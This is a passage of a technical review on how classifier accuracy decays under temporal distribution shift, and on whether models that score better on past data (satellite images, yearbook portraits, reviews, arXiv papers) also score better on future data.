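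The comparison also assumes that the two periods contain similar inputs. If later portraits all look different from earlier ones, a flexible model can learn a separate rule for each style and do well on both, whether or not the labelling rule has changed.

### Reweighting past examples

Reweighting past data can estimate how accurate the old model would be if only the mix of inputs had changed, which is called pure covariate shift. Each labelled past example gets the weight P_future(x) / P_past(x), so that the weighted past data has the same mix of inputs as the future data. The model's weighted accuracy on the past examples is the estimate.

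In the growth case, titles with "attack" get a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and the others get 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The weighted accuracy is 77%, which matches the observed future accuracy, so covariate shift accounts for the whole loss. In the relabelling case, every weight is 1 and the weighted accuracy is 89%, so a change in the inputs cannot explain the 12-point drop to the observed 77%.

This method needs inputs from the future period, but it can predict accuracy without their labels. Most importantly, it needs *overlap*, meaning that every kind of future input must also have occurred in the past. If a tenth of future titles contain a word that no past title contained, there are no past examples to reweight for those titles, and the past gives no information about the model's accuracy on them. Partial overlap also makes the estimate noisy, because a few unusual past examples carry most of the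 weight. A second classifier, trained to distinguish past inputs from future ones, can check for overlap. If it is nearly always right, the periods barely overlap, as would probably happen with portraits taken 30 years apart.

### Dividing a drop into parts

Cai and colleagues deal with limited overlap by comparing the labelling rules only where the periods share inputs. They define a shared distribution S, which gives each input x a weight proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are its probabilities in the past and the future. The weight is large only when x is common in both. Let R_P(x) be the model's error rate on x under the past labelling rule and R_Q(x) its error rate under the future rule. The rise in error from past to future is the sum of three terms:

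1. E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], the extra error because harder inputs, already present in the past, are more common.
2. E_S[R_Q − R_P], the extra error because the labels of shared inputs have changed.
3. E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], the extra error on inputs that were rare or absent in the past.

In practice, they train a classifier to tell the two periods apart. When the samples are of equal size, each past example is weighted by its estimated probability of coming from the future, and each future example by its estimated probability of coming from the past. The formulas give these results for the "attack" example, in percentage points.

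| Change | Harder shared inputs | Changed labels | Newer inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 4.8 | 0 | 7.2 | 12 |
| Relabelling | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Both at once | 4.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 48 |

When both changes happen, accuracy falls to 41%, a loss of 48 points instead of the 24 expected from adding their separate losses, because the titles that changed category are also the ones that became common. There is no single correct way to divide this loss between the two changes. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses *Shapley values*, which average the effect of each change over every order in which the changes could happen. Whichever change comes first lowers accuracy by 12 points and the other lowers it by 36, so each is assigned 24. Under the formulas of Cai and colleagues, the inputs account for 26.4 points and the labels for 21.6. A related method,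 DetectShift, from *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022), tests whether P(x), P(y), P(x | y) or P(y | x) has changed, but a detected change does not necessarily reduce accuracy.

Cai and colleagues checked their method on a shift whose cause they knew. They trained an employment model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population. The method attributed 17.2 points of the loss to inputs that were rare in training and almost none to changed labels, as it should. It needs some labelled future data, compares only two distributions at a time, and doesn't apply if the periods share no inputs. It also counts a change of labels that affects only new inputs as a change in the inputs.

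Their result on FMoW's satellite images comes closest to separating the causes of drift in a Wild-Time dataset. An ordinarily trained model lost 7.4 points between images from before 2013 and images from 2016 onwards. Changes in labels accounted for −0.04 points of the loss (standard error 0.4), harder inputs of kinds found in both periods for 2.8, and inputs new to the later period for 4.6. This suggests that FMoW's drift is almost entirely covariate shift, although region changed along with time.

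But Cai and colleagues compared the images using the model's internal features instead of their pixels, and the breakdown was very different for another model. They also trained a network with DANN, a method that tries to make features from the two periods indistinguishable. Its total loss was similar, at 7.0 points, but 5.3 of them came from a change in the labels given the features. Both models used the same images and labels, so the difference came from the features. DANN had apparently produced similar features for images with different uses. Attributions of this kind therefore depend on both the model and the dataset.

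### Which changes can reverse the order of models?

Suppose that a buyer in the "attack" example must choose between the keyword rule and a trivial classifier that always answers "machine learning".

| Classifier | Past | After growth | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 89% | 77% | 77% |
| Always "machine learning" | 83% | 59% | 95% |

The keyword rule's lead widens after growth, but the rule falls 18 points behind after relabelling because it relied on a pattern that no longer holds.

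Covariate shift can still change the order of models, however. If the labels stay fixed, a model's future accuracy is the average of its accuracies on different kinds of input, weighted by how common each kind will be. A model that is at least as accurate as another on every kind will stay at least as accurate overall, however the mix changes. If it is ahead only on the common kinds, a shift towards the rare ones can reverse the order, as with models D and E earlier. The order can also change when new kinds of input appear, because neither model has a past accuracy on them.

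Concept shift can also leave the ranking of models intact. If 10% of the labels in a two-class task flip at random, models with 95% and 90% accuracy fall to 86% and 82%. The ranking reverses only if labels change on the inputs where the better model had gained its lead. When covariate and concept shift occur together, the ranking should hold if few labels change or if the changes affect all models alike. It is at risk if many labels change and the leading models handle the affected inputs differently from the rest.

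The closest published test uses tables of census and traffic data instead of images or text. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues trained 22 algorithms with 200 settings each on data from one place or year and tested them on data from another. They fitted a straight line to the raw accuracies and used the method of Cai and colleagues to estimate how much of one well-tuned model's loss came from a change in P(y | x).

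| Shift | Accuracy drop in points | Share of the drop from P(y given x) | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older people (simulated) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
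| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |

The two shifts that came mainly from changes in the inputs have the strongest linear fits, and one of them is the only shift over time. The coverage task gives the cleanest comparison, with an R² of 0.75 between years and 0.38 between states. Liu and colleagues also found that the ranking of algorithms varied substantially across the shifts dominated by changes in P(y | x). But a larger share of concept shift does not always mean a worse fit. The taxi data, with 100% concept shift, have a better fit than the accident data, with 60%. One temporal pair is also too little evidence to show that drift over time is usually covariate shift.

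Across 169 pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, Liu and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a change in P(y | x), or concept shift, in 80% of cases according to their introduction and 87% according to their results section. A 2025 revision, retitled *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), covers 172 pairs from eight datasets and again finds concept shift the most prevalent. Liu and colleagues suspect the cause is missing information, since a census record omits much of what determines a person's income. They expect less concept shift in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what a person would need to label it. If they are right, the ranking of models should change less on satellite images than on hospital records, because diagnosis codes omit much of what determines whether a patient returns.

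## Do models that do better on past data also do better on future data?

The first large test of whether models that do better on past data also do better on later data used satellite images. It was part of the study in which Miller and colleagues proposed accuracy on the line. They trained more than 3,000 models, mostly on small photographs of everyday objects, and computed about 100,000 test scores, including scores for copies of the models saved partway through training. Most of their test sets differ from the training data in how the images were collected or altered. Only the satellite images also differ in date.

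### The line for satellite images

Miller and colleagues trained models on 2002–2013 images from FMoW-WILDS, the dataset from which Yao and colleagues made FMoW-Time. In-distribution accuracy came from 11,327 held-out images from the same years, and future accuracy from 22,108 images from 2016–2018. The 162 models ranged from simple methods that work directly on the pixels, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, to deep convolutional networks. A linear fit between the two accuracies on the probit scale had an R² of 0.984. Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved its two accuracies along the same line.

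This is weaker evidence about time than the R² suggests. The horizontal axis shows a model's average accuracy worldwide, but the vertical axis shows its accuracy in its worst of five world regions. That region was generally Africa, which has the second-fewest training images. A model may have been just as poor on African images in 2010, so the drop from one axis to the other reflects a change of region as well as a change of date.

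Miller and colleagues remove most of this mismatch in their appendix, where they also report average accuracy over all regions and add a second test set of 19,915 images from 2013–2016. All four combinations of period and scoring rule have an R² of at least 0.98, so the line doesn't depend on scoring the worst region. But the mix of regions still differs between the periods, as Cai and colleagues pointed out. All the models also have the same cutoff, and the latest images are only about five years newer than the training data.

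The models also vary widely in quality. Miller and colleagues dropped only those below 10% accuracy, so much of the R² comes from good classifiers beating very poor ones, and it is little help in choosing between two similar ones. FMoW is also a favourable case, because the ranking of models is usually more stable when the labels stay fixed, and Cai and colleagues attributed almost none of an ordinarily trained model's loss on these images to changed labels.

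*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) refitted the line for neural networks only and obtained a probit slope of 0.952, an intercept of −0.163 and an R² of 0.998. By this line, a model with 40% accuracy on past images gets 34% on later ones, and a model with 60% gets 53%, so a 20-point lead shrinks to about 19. The predicted 7-point loss at 60% is close to the 7.4 points that Cai and colleagues measured for average accuracy, so Baek and colleagues probably used average accuracy rather than worst-region accuracy.

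They reused models that Miller and colleagues had trained, so their fit isn't independent confirmation. On the same images, they also measured how often two networks agreed, meaning that both gave the same answer, right or wrong. The rate of agreement on later images was a straight-line function of the rate on past images, with a slope (0.954) close to that for accuracy and an R² of 0.995. Agreement can be measured without labels, so a user could check for a line before anyone has labelled the new data.

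### When the line breaks

Baek and colleagues found no such line on two other real-world shifts. On Camelyon17, where models detect tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that was not in the training data, R² was 0.26. On iWildCam, where models identify animals in photographs from new camera traps, it was 0.74. Miller and colleagues found that Camelyon17 models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital, so a buyer could not have told from that accuracy which models would work there.

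Baek and colleagues mention Mania and Sra's explanation for the straight-line relationship between models' accuracies on two datasets. It assumes that a weaker model is rarely right on an example that a stronger model gets wrong. If this never happens, changing the mix of examples cannot put the weaker model ahead, as long as the labels stay fixed. This explains why the models' ranking might stay the same, but a straight line also requires that their patterns of shared errors change little between the two datasets.

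The relation also depends on how researchers hold out the past data. An early version of iWildCam assigned photographs at random to training and in-distribution test sets. Camera traps take pictures in bursts, so near-copies of the same scene ended up in both. With that split, Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relation between accuracy on the held-out photographs and accuracy on new cameras. Pretrained models had similar, high scores on the first but very different scores on the second. The relation became clearer in a later version that split the photographs by date. Wild-Time's version of MIMIC-IV may have the same weakness as the random split, because its held-out admissions can belong to patients who are also in the training data.

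The relation can even turn negative. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports an experiment on a modified version of the satellite data, in which the type of building or land use is artificially correlated with the region. This shortcut fails on the ordinary FMoW test images. Some training labels were also wrong (label noise). Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower accuracy on the test images. When training stopped short of a perfect fit, the relation was positive but weaker than without label noise. Neither the shortcut nor the label noise reversed the relation on its own.

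Real time-split data could have both features, since subject categories can be wrong and a word that indicates a category in one period may not indicate it later. But the strong shortcut in the experiment was added on purpose, so the result shows that a reversal can happen but not how often it does.

### Sixty models on three long timelines

The 2026 study by Holzinger and Colletti is a better test of time than FMoW because it has many cutoffs and longer gaps. They used three datasets:

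| Dataset | Period | Time slices | Task | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 1905–2013 | 104 years | Label the sitter male or female | 21 |
| Amazon Reviews | 2014–2023 | 20 half-years | Predict the star rating from the text | 19 |
| arXiv | 2000–2025 | 26 years | Assign papers to seven subject categories | 20 |

For each cutoff date, Holzinger and Colletti trained a model on 70% of the examples from every slice up to that date. They then tested it on the remaining 30% of each of those slices and on all the examples from each later slice, which gave one row of an accuracy matrix. They averaged the results over five random seeds on Yearbook and three on the text datasets. They did not tune each model separately, and they used the network as it stood after a fixed number of passes through the data.

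For each dataset, twelve models learned the task with trainable layers of small, medium and large size. The remaining models (9, 7 and 8 for the three datasets) are frozen pretrained encoders, networks that turn an image or a text into a list of numbers. Their weights had been trained on other data and stayed fixed while a simple output layer learned to predict the label.

Holzinger and Colletti advise against choosing a design by in-distribution accuracy alone, because the model with the best held-out score is often the least robust after deployment. By robustness they mostly mean low decay, but readers can also use their result tables to check how well in-distribution accuracy predicts future accuracy, which matters more to a buyer.

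### A line through the yearbook models

For Yearbook, the main table lists each model's average future accuracy and its decay, which add up to its average in-distribution accuracy. The table below shows eight of the 21 models. The in-distribution figures and the last column are calculated from the published numbers. The last column compares each model's lead over guessing (taken as 50%) on future portraits with its lead on past ones.

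| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Future accuracy | Decay | Share of the lead over guessing that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 68% |
| Large residual network | 90.0% | 76.1% | 13.9 | 65% |
| Large multilayer perceptron | 84.9% | 72.7% | 12.2 | 65% |
| ConvNeXt-S (frozen) | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 69% |
| Medium vision transformer | 76.2% | 66.1% | 10.1 | 61% |
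| CLIP-B32 (frozen) | 73.2% | 64.1% | 9.1 | 61% |
| Small multilayer perceptron | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 63% |
| DINOv3-S (frozen) | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |

An ordinary least-squares fit to all 21 models gives

future accuracy = 0.77 × in-distribution accuracy + 7.6,

with both accuracies in percentage points. R² is 0.99. This fit is a calculation from the published table and does not appear in the paper. Eighteen of the models lie within 0.7 points of the line, and the furthest is 1.7 points away. On the probit scale, the slope is 0.58 and R² is 0.985, so the change of scale doesn't improve the fit here.

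In-distribution accuracy predicts average future accuracy on these portraits very well. The 14 models with the highest in-distribution accuracy rank in exactly the same order by future accuracy. Of the 210 pairs of models, only four change order, and all four involve models with 69% to 73% accuracy on past portraits.

The line also explains why Holzinger and Colletti saw the most accurate models decay most. Subtracting the predicted future accuracy from the in-distribution accuracy gives

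decay = 0.23 × in-distribution accuracy − 7.6.

Whenever the raw slope is between 0 and 1, a more accurate model loses more points but stays ahead. For example, the line predicts that a model at 90% will fall 13 points to about 77%, and one at 70% will fall 9 points to about 61%, so the lead shrinks from 20 points to about 15.

In-distribution accuracy therefore also predicts decay, accounting for about 92% of its variation among the 21 models. More accurate models decay more, as Holzinger and Colletti describe. But low decay partly reflects having less accuracy to lose. The small perceptron keeps a smaller share of its lead over guessing than the large convolutional network does, and DINOv3-S, which Holzinger and Colletti call the steadiest of the frozen encoders, loses half of its lead.

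Averaging over the whole matrix cancels out most of the random variation between cutoffs and seeds, which puts the models closer to the line than they would be with a single training run. Future accuracy on these portraits can vary by several points between runs, so a buyer who trains each candidate once will see a less orderly ranking, particularly near the top, where the two best convolutional networks differ by only 0.6 points in future accuracy.

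The other side effect is that the decay looks larger than drift alone would make it. Models with earlier cutoffs are tested on more future years, so they count for more in the average future accuracy. In a full matrix of 104 years, the average diagonal cell has a cutoff halfway through the years, but the average future cell has one only about a third of the way through. Models with earlier cutoffs also had less training data, so part of the published decay comes from smaller training sets and would exist without any drift. This affects every model in the same way, so it should change the level of future accuracy more than the ranking of the models.

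### Reviews and scientific papers

On Amazon Reviews, models predict a number from one to five, so Holzinger and Colletti measure error instead of accuracy. They compute the mean squared error separately for each star rating and average the five results, so that the many five-star reviews don't dominate the score. Decay is the rise in this error from past to future reviews.

The recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, and the transformers, which relate all the words of a text to one another, have the lowest error on past reviews. But the recurrent networks also decay most, by up to 0.128, while the feed-forward networks, which average the numbers representing the words and ignore word order, decay by only 0.075 to 0.089. Based on these results and others at long time gaps, Holzinger and Colletti report that the ranking of models eventually inverts.

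The averages over the whole matrix show no such inversion. The six models with the lowest error on past reviews also have the lowest error on future ones, though in a different order. The recurrent networks decay more than the feed-forward networks but still have lower future errors (0.797 to 0.824, compared with 0.834 to 0.848). DeBERTa-v3, a frozen encoder, has the lowest decay (0.043) but ranks only tenth of 19 on future reviews. These averages are compatible with an inversion at the longest gaps, because most pairs of cutoff and test date are closer together.

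The same calculation as for Yearbook gives the lines below. They use raw scores and do not appear in the paper. The last two columns exclude the frozen encoders.

| Dataset and score | Slope, all models | R², all models | Slope, 12 trained models | R², 12 trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook, accuracy | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.74 | above 0.99 |
| Amazon Reviews, error | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
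| arXiv, AUC | 1.66 | 0.98 | 1.27 | 0.62 |

The high R² for Amazon depends partly on the frozen encoders, which have much higher errors than most of the other models and so widen the range of the fit. Among the 12 trained models, the fit is still good, but models can still change rank noticeably. For example, the small convolutional text model ranks seventh of all 19 models on past reviews and eleventh on future ones.

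On arXiv, nearly all the models do about equally well. The trained models' AUC ranges only from 97.3% to 98.1% in-distribution and from 93.9% to 95.2% on future papers. The published scores are rounded to a tenth of a point, so the R² of 0.62 is uncertain. The fit for all 20 models looks much stronger because it includes two weak frozen encoders, DeBERTa-v3 and ELECTRA, which score 92.6% and 91.7% on past papers and 86.1% and 84.4% on future ones. Without these two, R² is 0.94 and the slope is 1.29.

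A slope above 1 means that differences between models grow over time, but here the growth is mostly an effect of the scale. The best and worst models differ by 6.4 points on past papers and 10.8 on future ones. After the probit transformation, the differences are 0.69 and 0.65, so the gap is about the same size in both periods.

The arXiv results also contradict the idea that accurate models decay more. The two least accurate models lose 6.5 and 7.3 points, while most of the others lose about 3. On Yearbook, more accurate models do tend to decay more. On Amazon the relation is weak, since in-distribution error accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in decay. But on all three datasets, models that do better on past data also do better on average on future data.

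Holzinger and Colletti note that they did no formal significance tests and that the model families differ in size as well as design. They advise readers to look at patterns between families instead of each model's exact rank. The same advice applies to the lines above, which show reliably that strong families stay ahead of weak ones, but much less reliably which of two similar networks will be better.

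### Pretrained models that may have seen the future

Pretraining blurs the split between past and future data. Suppose someone takes an encoder released in 2019, trains an output layer on papers up to 2008, and tests it on papers from 2015. The encoder may have learned from text written in 2015, which would make the model's future accuracy higher than anyone could have achieved in 2008. Its in-distribution accuracy is also misleading, because its training data extend well beyond 2008.

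All the text models in the 2026 study have this problem to some degree. Holzinger and Colletti built the 12 trained models for each text dataset on top of a frozen RoBERTa, a language encoder published in 2019, because each time slice had too few examples to train an encoder from scratch. They suggest that accuracy on arXiv falls so little because RoBERTa had already learned the vocabulary of later papers. If so, a model with a true 2008 cutoff would lose more than the measured loss of about 3 points. The problem is smaller for Amazon reviews written after 2019, which RoBERTa cannot have seen.

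Wild-Time has the same weakness. Its text model, DistilBERT, also dates from 2019, while the HuffPost headlines end in 2018 and the arXiv training titles in 2016. DistilBERT could have learned about people and events in the "future" headlines before it was trained on the past ones. The 9-point drop on HuffPost may therefore be smaller than it would have been with a model built in 2015.

Miller and colleagues' toy model no longer guarantees a line if extra training data contain information about the direction of the shift, and a classifier trained on such data can lie above the line. They simulated this leakage by adding 50 or 100 training examples from a distribution resembling the shifted one. Accuracy rose on the shifted data and fell on the original data, and models trained with the same number of added examples roughly followed their own line.

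On real images, pretraining sometimes moves models off the line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on the new data. CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, lay above the line for photographs of everyday objects, even when Miller and colleagues trained a new output layer on the original training photographs. On iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. But on FMoW-WILDS, neither CLIP with a new output layer nor networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on satellite images deviated significantly from the line. Pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy in both periods, which moved the networks along the line. Miller and colleagues suggest that the results differ because web images include many everyday objects but few satellite images.

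Web images include many portraits, so one might expect Yearbook to resemble the everyday photographs. Researchers had published the yearbook portraits by 2015, and the encoders CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 all date from 2021 or later, so some of their pretraining collections may contain the portraits. None of the papers cited here checks this.

A proper test uses a line fitted only to the 12 models trained on the portraits. The line has a slope of 0.74 and an intercept of 10.2. The table shows each frozen encoder's effective robustness on the raw scale, which is how far it lies from this line.

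| Frozen encoder | Type of pretraining | In-distribution accuracy | Distance from the line in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | ImageNet labels | 79.8% | +1.5 |
| CLIP-B32 | Images with captions | 73.2% | −0.1 |
| ResNet50-IN | ImageNet labels | 70.6% | −0.4 |
| EVA02-B | Filling in hidden parts of images | 72.7% | −0.4 |
| SigLIP-B | Images with captions | 71.6% | −0.6 |
| DINOv3-S | Images without labels | 65.8% | −0.9 |
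| MAE-B | Filling in hidden parts of images | 67.4% | −0.9 |
| DINOv2-S | Images without labels | 72.5% | −1.0 |
| ViT-S16-IN21k | Larger set of ImageNet labels | 72.2% | −1.7 |

The frozen encoders lie close to the line, and eight of the nine are slightly below it. They decay less than the convolutional networks, as Holzinger and Colletti report, but they also have lower in-distribution accuracy. The line predicts that a model trained on the portraits with the same accuracy would decay about as little.

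This doesn't show that leakage is absent. An encoder that has seen portraits from every decade could be better on both past and future portraits, which would move it along the line. The frozen encoders were also at a large disadvantage, because they learned the task through an output layer with only about 800 to 4,000 weights, while most of the trained networks had hundreds of thousands or more. Fine-tuning all of an encoder's weights might give different results. To measure leakage, researchers could pretrain the same encoder several times on data ending at different dates and compare the copies on the same future portraits. Neither Holzinger and Colletti nor Miller and colleagues did this.

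On Amazon Reviews, six of the seven frozen encoders have a higher future error than the line for the trained models predicts, and the seventh, DeBERTa-v3, has a lower one. This is weak evidence because all seven have higher in-distribution errors than any trained model, which means the line has to be extended beyond its data. ModernBERT, the most recent encoder, dates from 2024, after the last review in the dataset, yet it has the highest future error of all 19 models.

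### Other time-split datasets

Recent work on other time splits mostly addresses different questions. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) applies new metrics to the Wild-Time datasets and argues that a lasting gap between in-distribution and future accuracy often reflects delayed adaptation rather than a complete failure to generalize. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) studies neural networks on timestamped tables, mainly how to divide past data between training and validation.

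The public health coverage data of Liu and colleagues come closer, but they cover only one task and one pair of years. The linear relationship between models' performance in 2010 and in 2017 has an R² of 0.75, which is much weaker than the relationships for satellite images and portraits.

A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that compares many models' past and future accuracy on HuffPost, although one may exist. Such a comparison would be useful because the strongest linear relationships between past and future accuracy so far come from satellite images and portraits. If Liu and colleagues are right that concept shift is more common where the input omits much of what determines the label, those relationships are a poor guide to results on headlines or hospital admissions.

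## How does the relation change as the time gap grows?

The probit slope of 0.58 for the yearbook models averages over every pair of cutoff and test year, so it mixes gaps of one year with gaps of nearly a century. The slope a user needs depends on how long they will use a classifier before retraining it, which could be one year or several decades. The toy case of Miller and colleagues suggests how the slope might change with the gap, and the published results for single cutoffs allow a rough check.

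### The line in the Gaussian model

The toy case can be extended to noise of any shape. Call its two classes y = +1 and y = −1. The inputs of class y follow a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the inputs spread in each direction and how the features vary together. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the features, w·x, and answers +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative, so it is right whenever y(w·x) is positive. In both classes, y(w·x) has mean w·μ and standard deviation √(wᵀΣw). A Gaussian variable with mean m and standard deviation s is positive with probability Φ(m/s), which gives

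accuracy = Φ(w·μ / √(wᵀΣw)).

The probit accuracy is the fraction in brackets. Now suppose that drift multiplies the class means by α and stretches the noise by γ in every direction, so that Σ becomes γ²Σ. The top of the fraction changes by a factor of α and the bottom by a factor of γ, so

new probit accuracy = (α/γ) × old probit accuracy.

The factor doesn't depend on the weights w, so good and bad classifiers fall on the same line. The line passes through the point where both accuracies are 50%, because a classifier that guesses before the drift still guesses afterwards. Miller and colleagues simulated a shift with α = 0.7 in 100,000 dimensions and also moved the class means in a random direction. The linear classifiers followed the predicted line, and so did nearest-neighbour classifiers, which the proof doesn't cover.

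The derivation holds only if the noise keeps its shape. If it grows more in some directions than in others, the factor depends on w, and models with equal past accuracy can end up with different future accuracy. Suppose one classifier relies on a coarse feature with a mean of 1 and noise of 1, and another relies on a fine feature with a mean of 0.1 and noise of 0.1. Both have a past probit accuracy of 1, or 84.1%. If drift adds independent noise of 0.5 to both features, the first classifier's probit accuracy falls to 1/√1.25 = 0.89, or 81.4%, and the second's falls to 0.1/√0.26 = 0.20, or 57.8%. If drift had instead doubled the noise in each feature, both would have fallen to 69.1%.

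Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They added random noise to the test photographs in two ways and compared each model's accuracy before and after. The linear fit had an R² of 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in every direction and 0.93 when it had the same covariance as the photographs. The theory also implies that, under the first kind of noise, a penalty on large weights can make a classifier more robust instead of just moving it along the line.

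The two-feature example resembles Holzinger and Colletti's contrast between convolutional networks and simpler ones on the yearbook portraits. If they are right, the shape of the distribution changes as fashions change, and the more accurate networks should lose more accuracy than a common slope predicts.

### An illustration with time

Miller and colleagues consider a single shift, so the extension to time below is an illustration that doesn't come from their paper. Suppose that each decade multiplies every probit accuracy by the same factor ρ. After h decades, the slope is ρ^h. With ρ = 0.8, two models that start at 97.7% and 84.1% (2 and 1 on the probit scale) change as follows.

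| Gap | Slope | First model | Second model | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 14 |
| 1 decade | 0.80 | 94.5% | 78.8% | 16 |
| 2 decades | 0.64 | 90.0% | 73.9% | 16 |
| 5 decades | 0.33 | 74.4% | 62.8% | 12 |
| 10 decades | 0.11 | 58.5% | 54.3% | 4 |

The slope falls from the start, but the first model's lead in percentage points grows for almost two decades because both models move towards 50% accuracy, where the same probit difference corresponds to more points. For a buyer who cares about the number of correct answers, the falling slope does not reduce the first model's advantage until much later.

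In this illustration, the models' accuracies converge toward 50%, but their ranking never changes. On real data, the accuracies also scatter around the line, and the same amount of scatter lowers R² more as the slope falls. In the first section's example, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in past accuracy and a scatter of 0.07, R² would fall from 0.98 to 0.85 after five decades and 0.37 after ten. The scatter would probably grow too, because in the toy case it is proportional to how far the class means have moved in directions unrelated to the classifiers, and that distance should increase with time.

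### Forgetting curves

Holzinger and Colletti plot accuracy directly against the gap. Their *forgetting curve* for a model is

F(ℓ) = the mean over all cutoffs i of M(i, i + ℓ),

where M is the accuracy matrix and ℓ is the gap, counted in time slices. On Yearbook, the convolutional and residual networks start near 90% at a gap of zero and fall the fastest. As the gap widens, the curves draw together and then cross, and every model ends near 50%. The first and last of these changes match the illustration. The crossing does not, and it is the evidence behind the claim that the leading designs lose their advantage in the long run.

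Averaging over cutoffs makes the curve only partly independent of a model's training period, not fully independent as Holzinger and Colletti say, because the set of cutoffs changes with the gap. Yearbook has 104 yearly slices, so the point for a gap of zero averages over 104 cutoffs, but the point for a gap of 90 years averages over only the earliest 14. Every point beyond a gap of 69 years comes from cutoffs before 1944.

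The earliest models had very little training data. For the 1905 cutoff, every model's score on 1905 portraits is a multiple of ten percentage points, which fits a test set of two portraits scored in five runs. Since the test portion is 30% of each year, that would leave about five portraits for training. These models average between 44.7% and 50.7% on later portraits, and they would have done no better if fashions had never changed. The results at the largest time gaps therefore reflect a shortage of training data as well as drift, and the ranking of models near 50% is mostly due to chance.

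Models trained on more data keep their advantage for much longer. With a 1944 cutoff, the three convolutional networks average 80.3% on portraits from the next 69 years and the three residual networks 82.0%, against 70.0% for the multilayer perceptrons and 67.2% for the frozen encoders. Holzinger and Colletti don't list accuracy year by year, so the convolutional and residual networks could still have fallen behind the others late in that period, but their averages are too high for a general collapse to 50%.

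### Reviews by training cutoff

The Amazon reviews give the clearest sign that past differences between models become less predictive over time. Holzinger and Colletti list each model's error at four cutoffs and its average error over all later half-years. The table compares the three recurrent networks with the three feed-forward networks. The lead is how much lower the recurrent networks' average error is.

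| Cutoff | Average gap | Lead at the cutoff | Lead on later reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 6 months | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| First half of 2020 | 2 years | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| First half of 2017 | 3.5 years | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| First half of 2014 | 5 years | 0.02 | −0.11 |

The lead over the feed-forward networks shrinks as the average time gap grows, and at the longest average gap the feed-forward networks are ahead. This is why the ranking of models is said to invert far enough into the future.

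The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The 2014 models had only half a year of reviews to train on, and the three recurrent networks among them had errors of 0.790, 0.850 and 0.938, so their average lead of 0.02 over the feed-forward networks was small compared with the differences among them. The amount of training data also changes with the time gap throughout the table. A recurrent network trained on little data may learn patterns that don't last, even if reviews themselves change slowly.

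An inversion between families also needn't mislead someone who picks the model with the lowest error. At the 2014, 2017 and 2020 cutoffs, the model with the lowest error of the 19 was also the best on later reviews, and at the 2023 cutoff it came second. The best model at the 2014 cutoff was a medium-sized transformer, which belongs to neither family in the table.

### Lines at single cutoffs

For Yearbook and arXiv, Holzinger and Colletti likewise list every model's score at selected cutoffs and its average score over all later years. The table gives the lines fitted to these scores on the probit scale. The fits are calculated from the published numbers and don't appear in the paper. The arXiv scores are AUC rather than accuracy, but in the Gaussian model the probit of AUC is √2 times the probit of accuracy, so the slope has the same meaning.

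| Dataset and cutoff | Later years | Average gap in years | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook, 1944 | 1945–2013 | 35 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Yearbook, 1978 | 1979–2013 | 18 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Yearbook, 2012 | 2013 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.76 |
| arXiv, 2000 | 2001–2025 | 13 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| arXiv, 2008 | 2009–2025 | 9 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| arXiv, 2016 | 2017–2025 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| arXiv, 2024 | 2025 | 1 | 1.11 | above 0.99 |

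On both datasets, the slope is highest for a gap of one year and lowest for the longest average gap. The decline is uneven, since arXiv has a lower slope for 2016 than for 2008, and it doesn't follow a single rate. With ρ = 0.8 per decade, the slope would be about 0.46 at 35 years, close to the Yearbook figure for 1944, but 0.67 at 18 years, far below the 0.92 for 1978. A ρ below 1 cannot produce the slopes of 1.20 and 1.11. In the toy case, a slope above 1 means the classes have moved further apart relative to the noise, so the later year is easier.

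The 1944 line predicts that models scoring 98% and 85% on portraits from that year will average about 81% and 66% on later ones. As in the illustration, the low probit slope (0.45) does not shrink the lead in percentage points, which grows slightly from 13 to 15.

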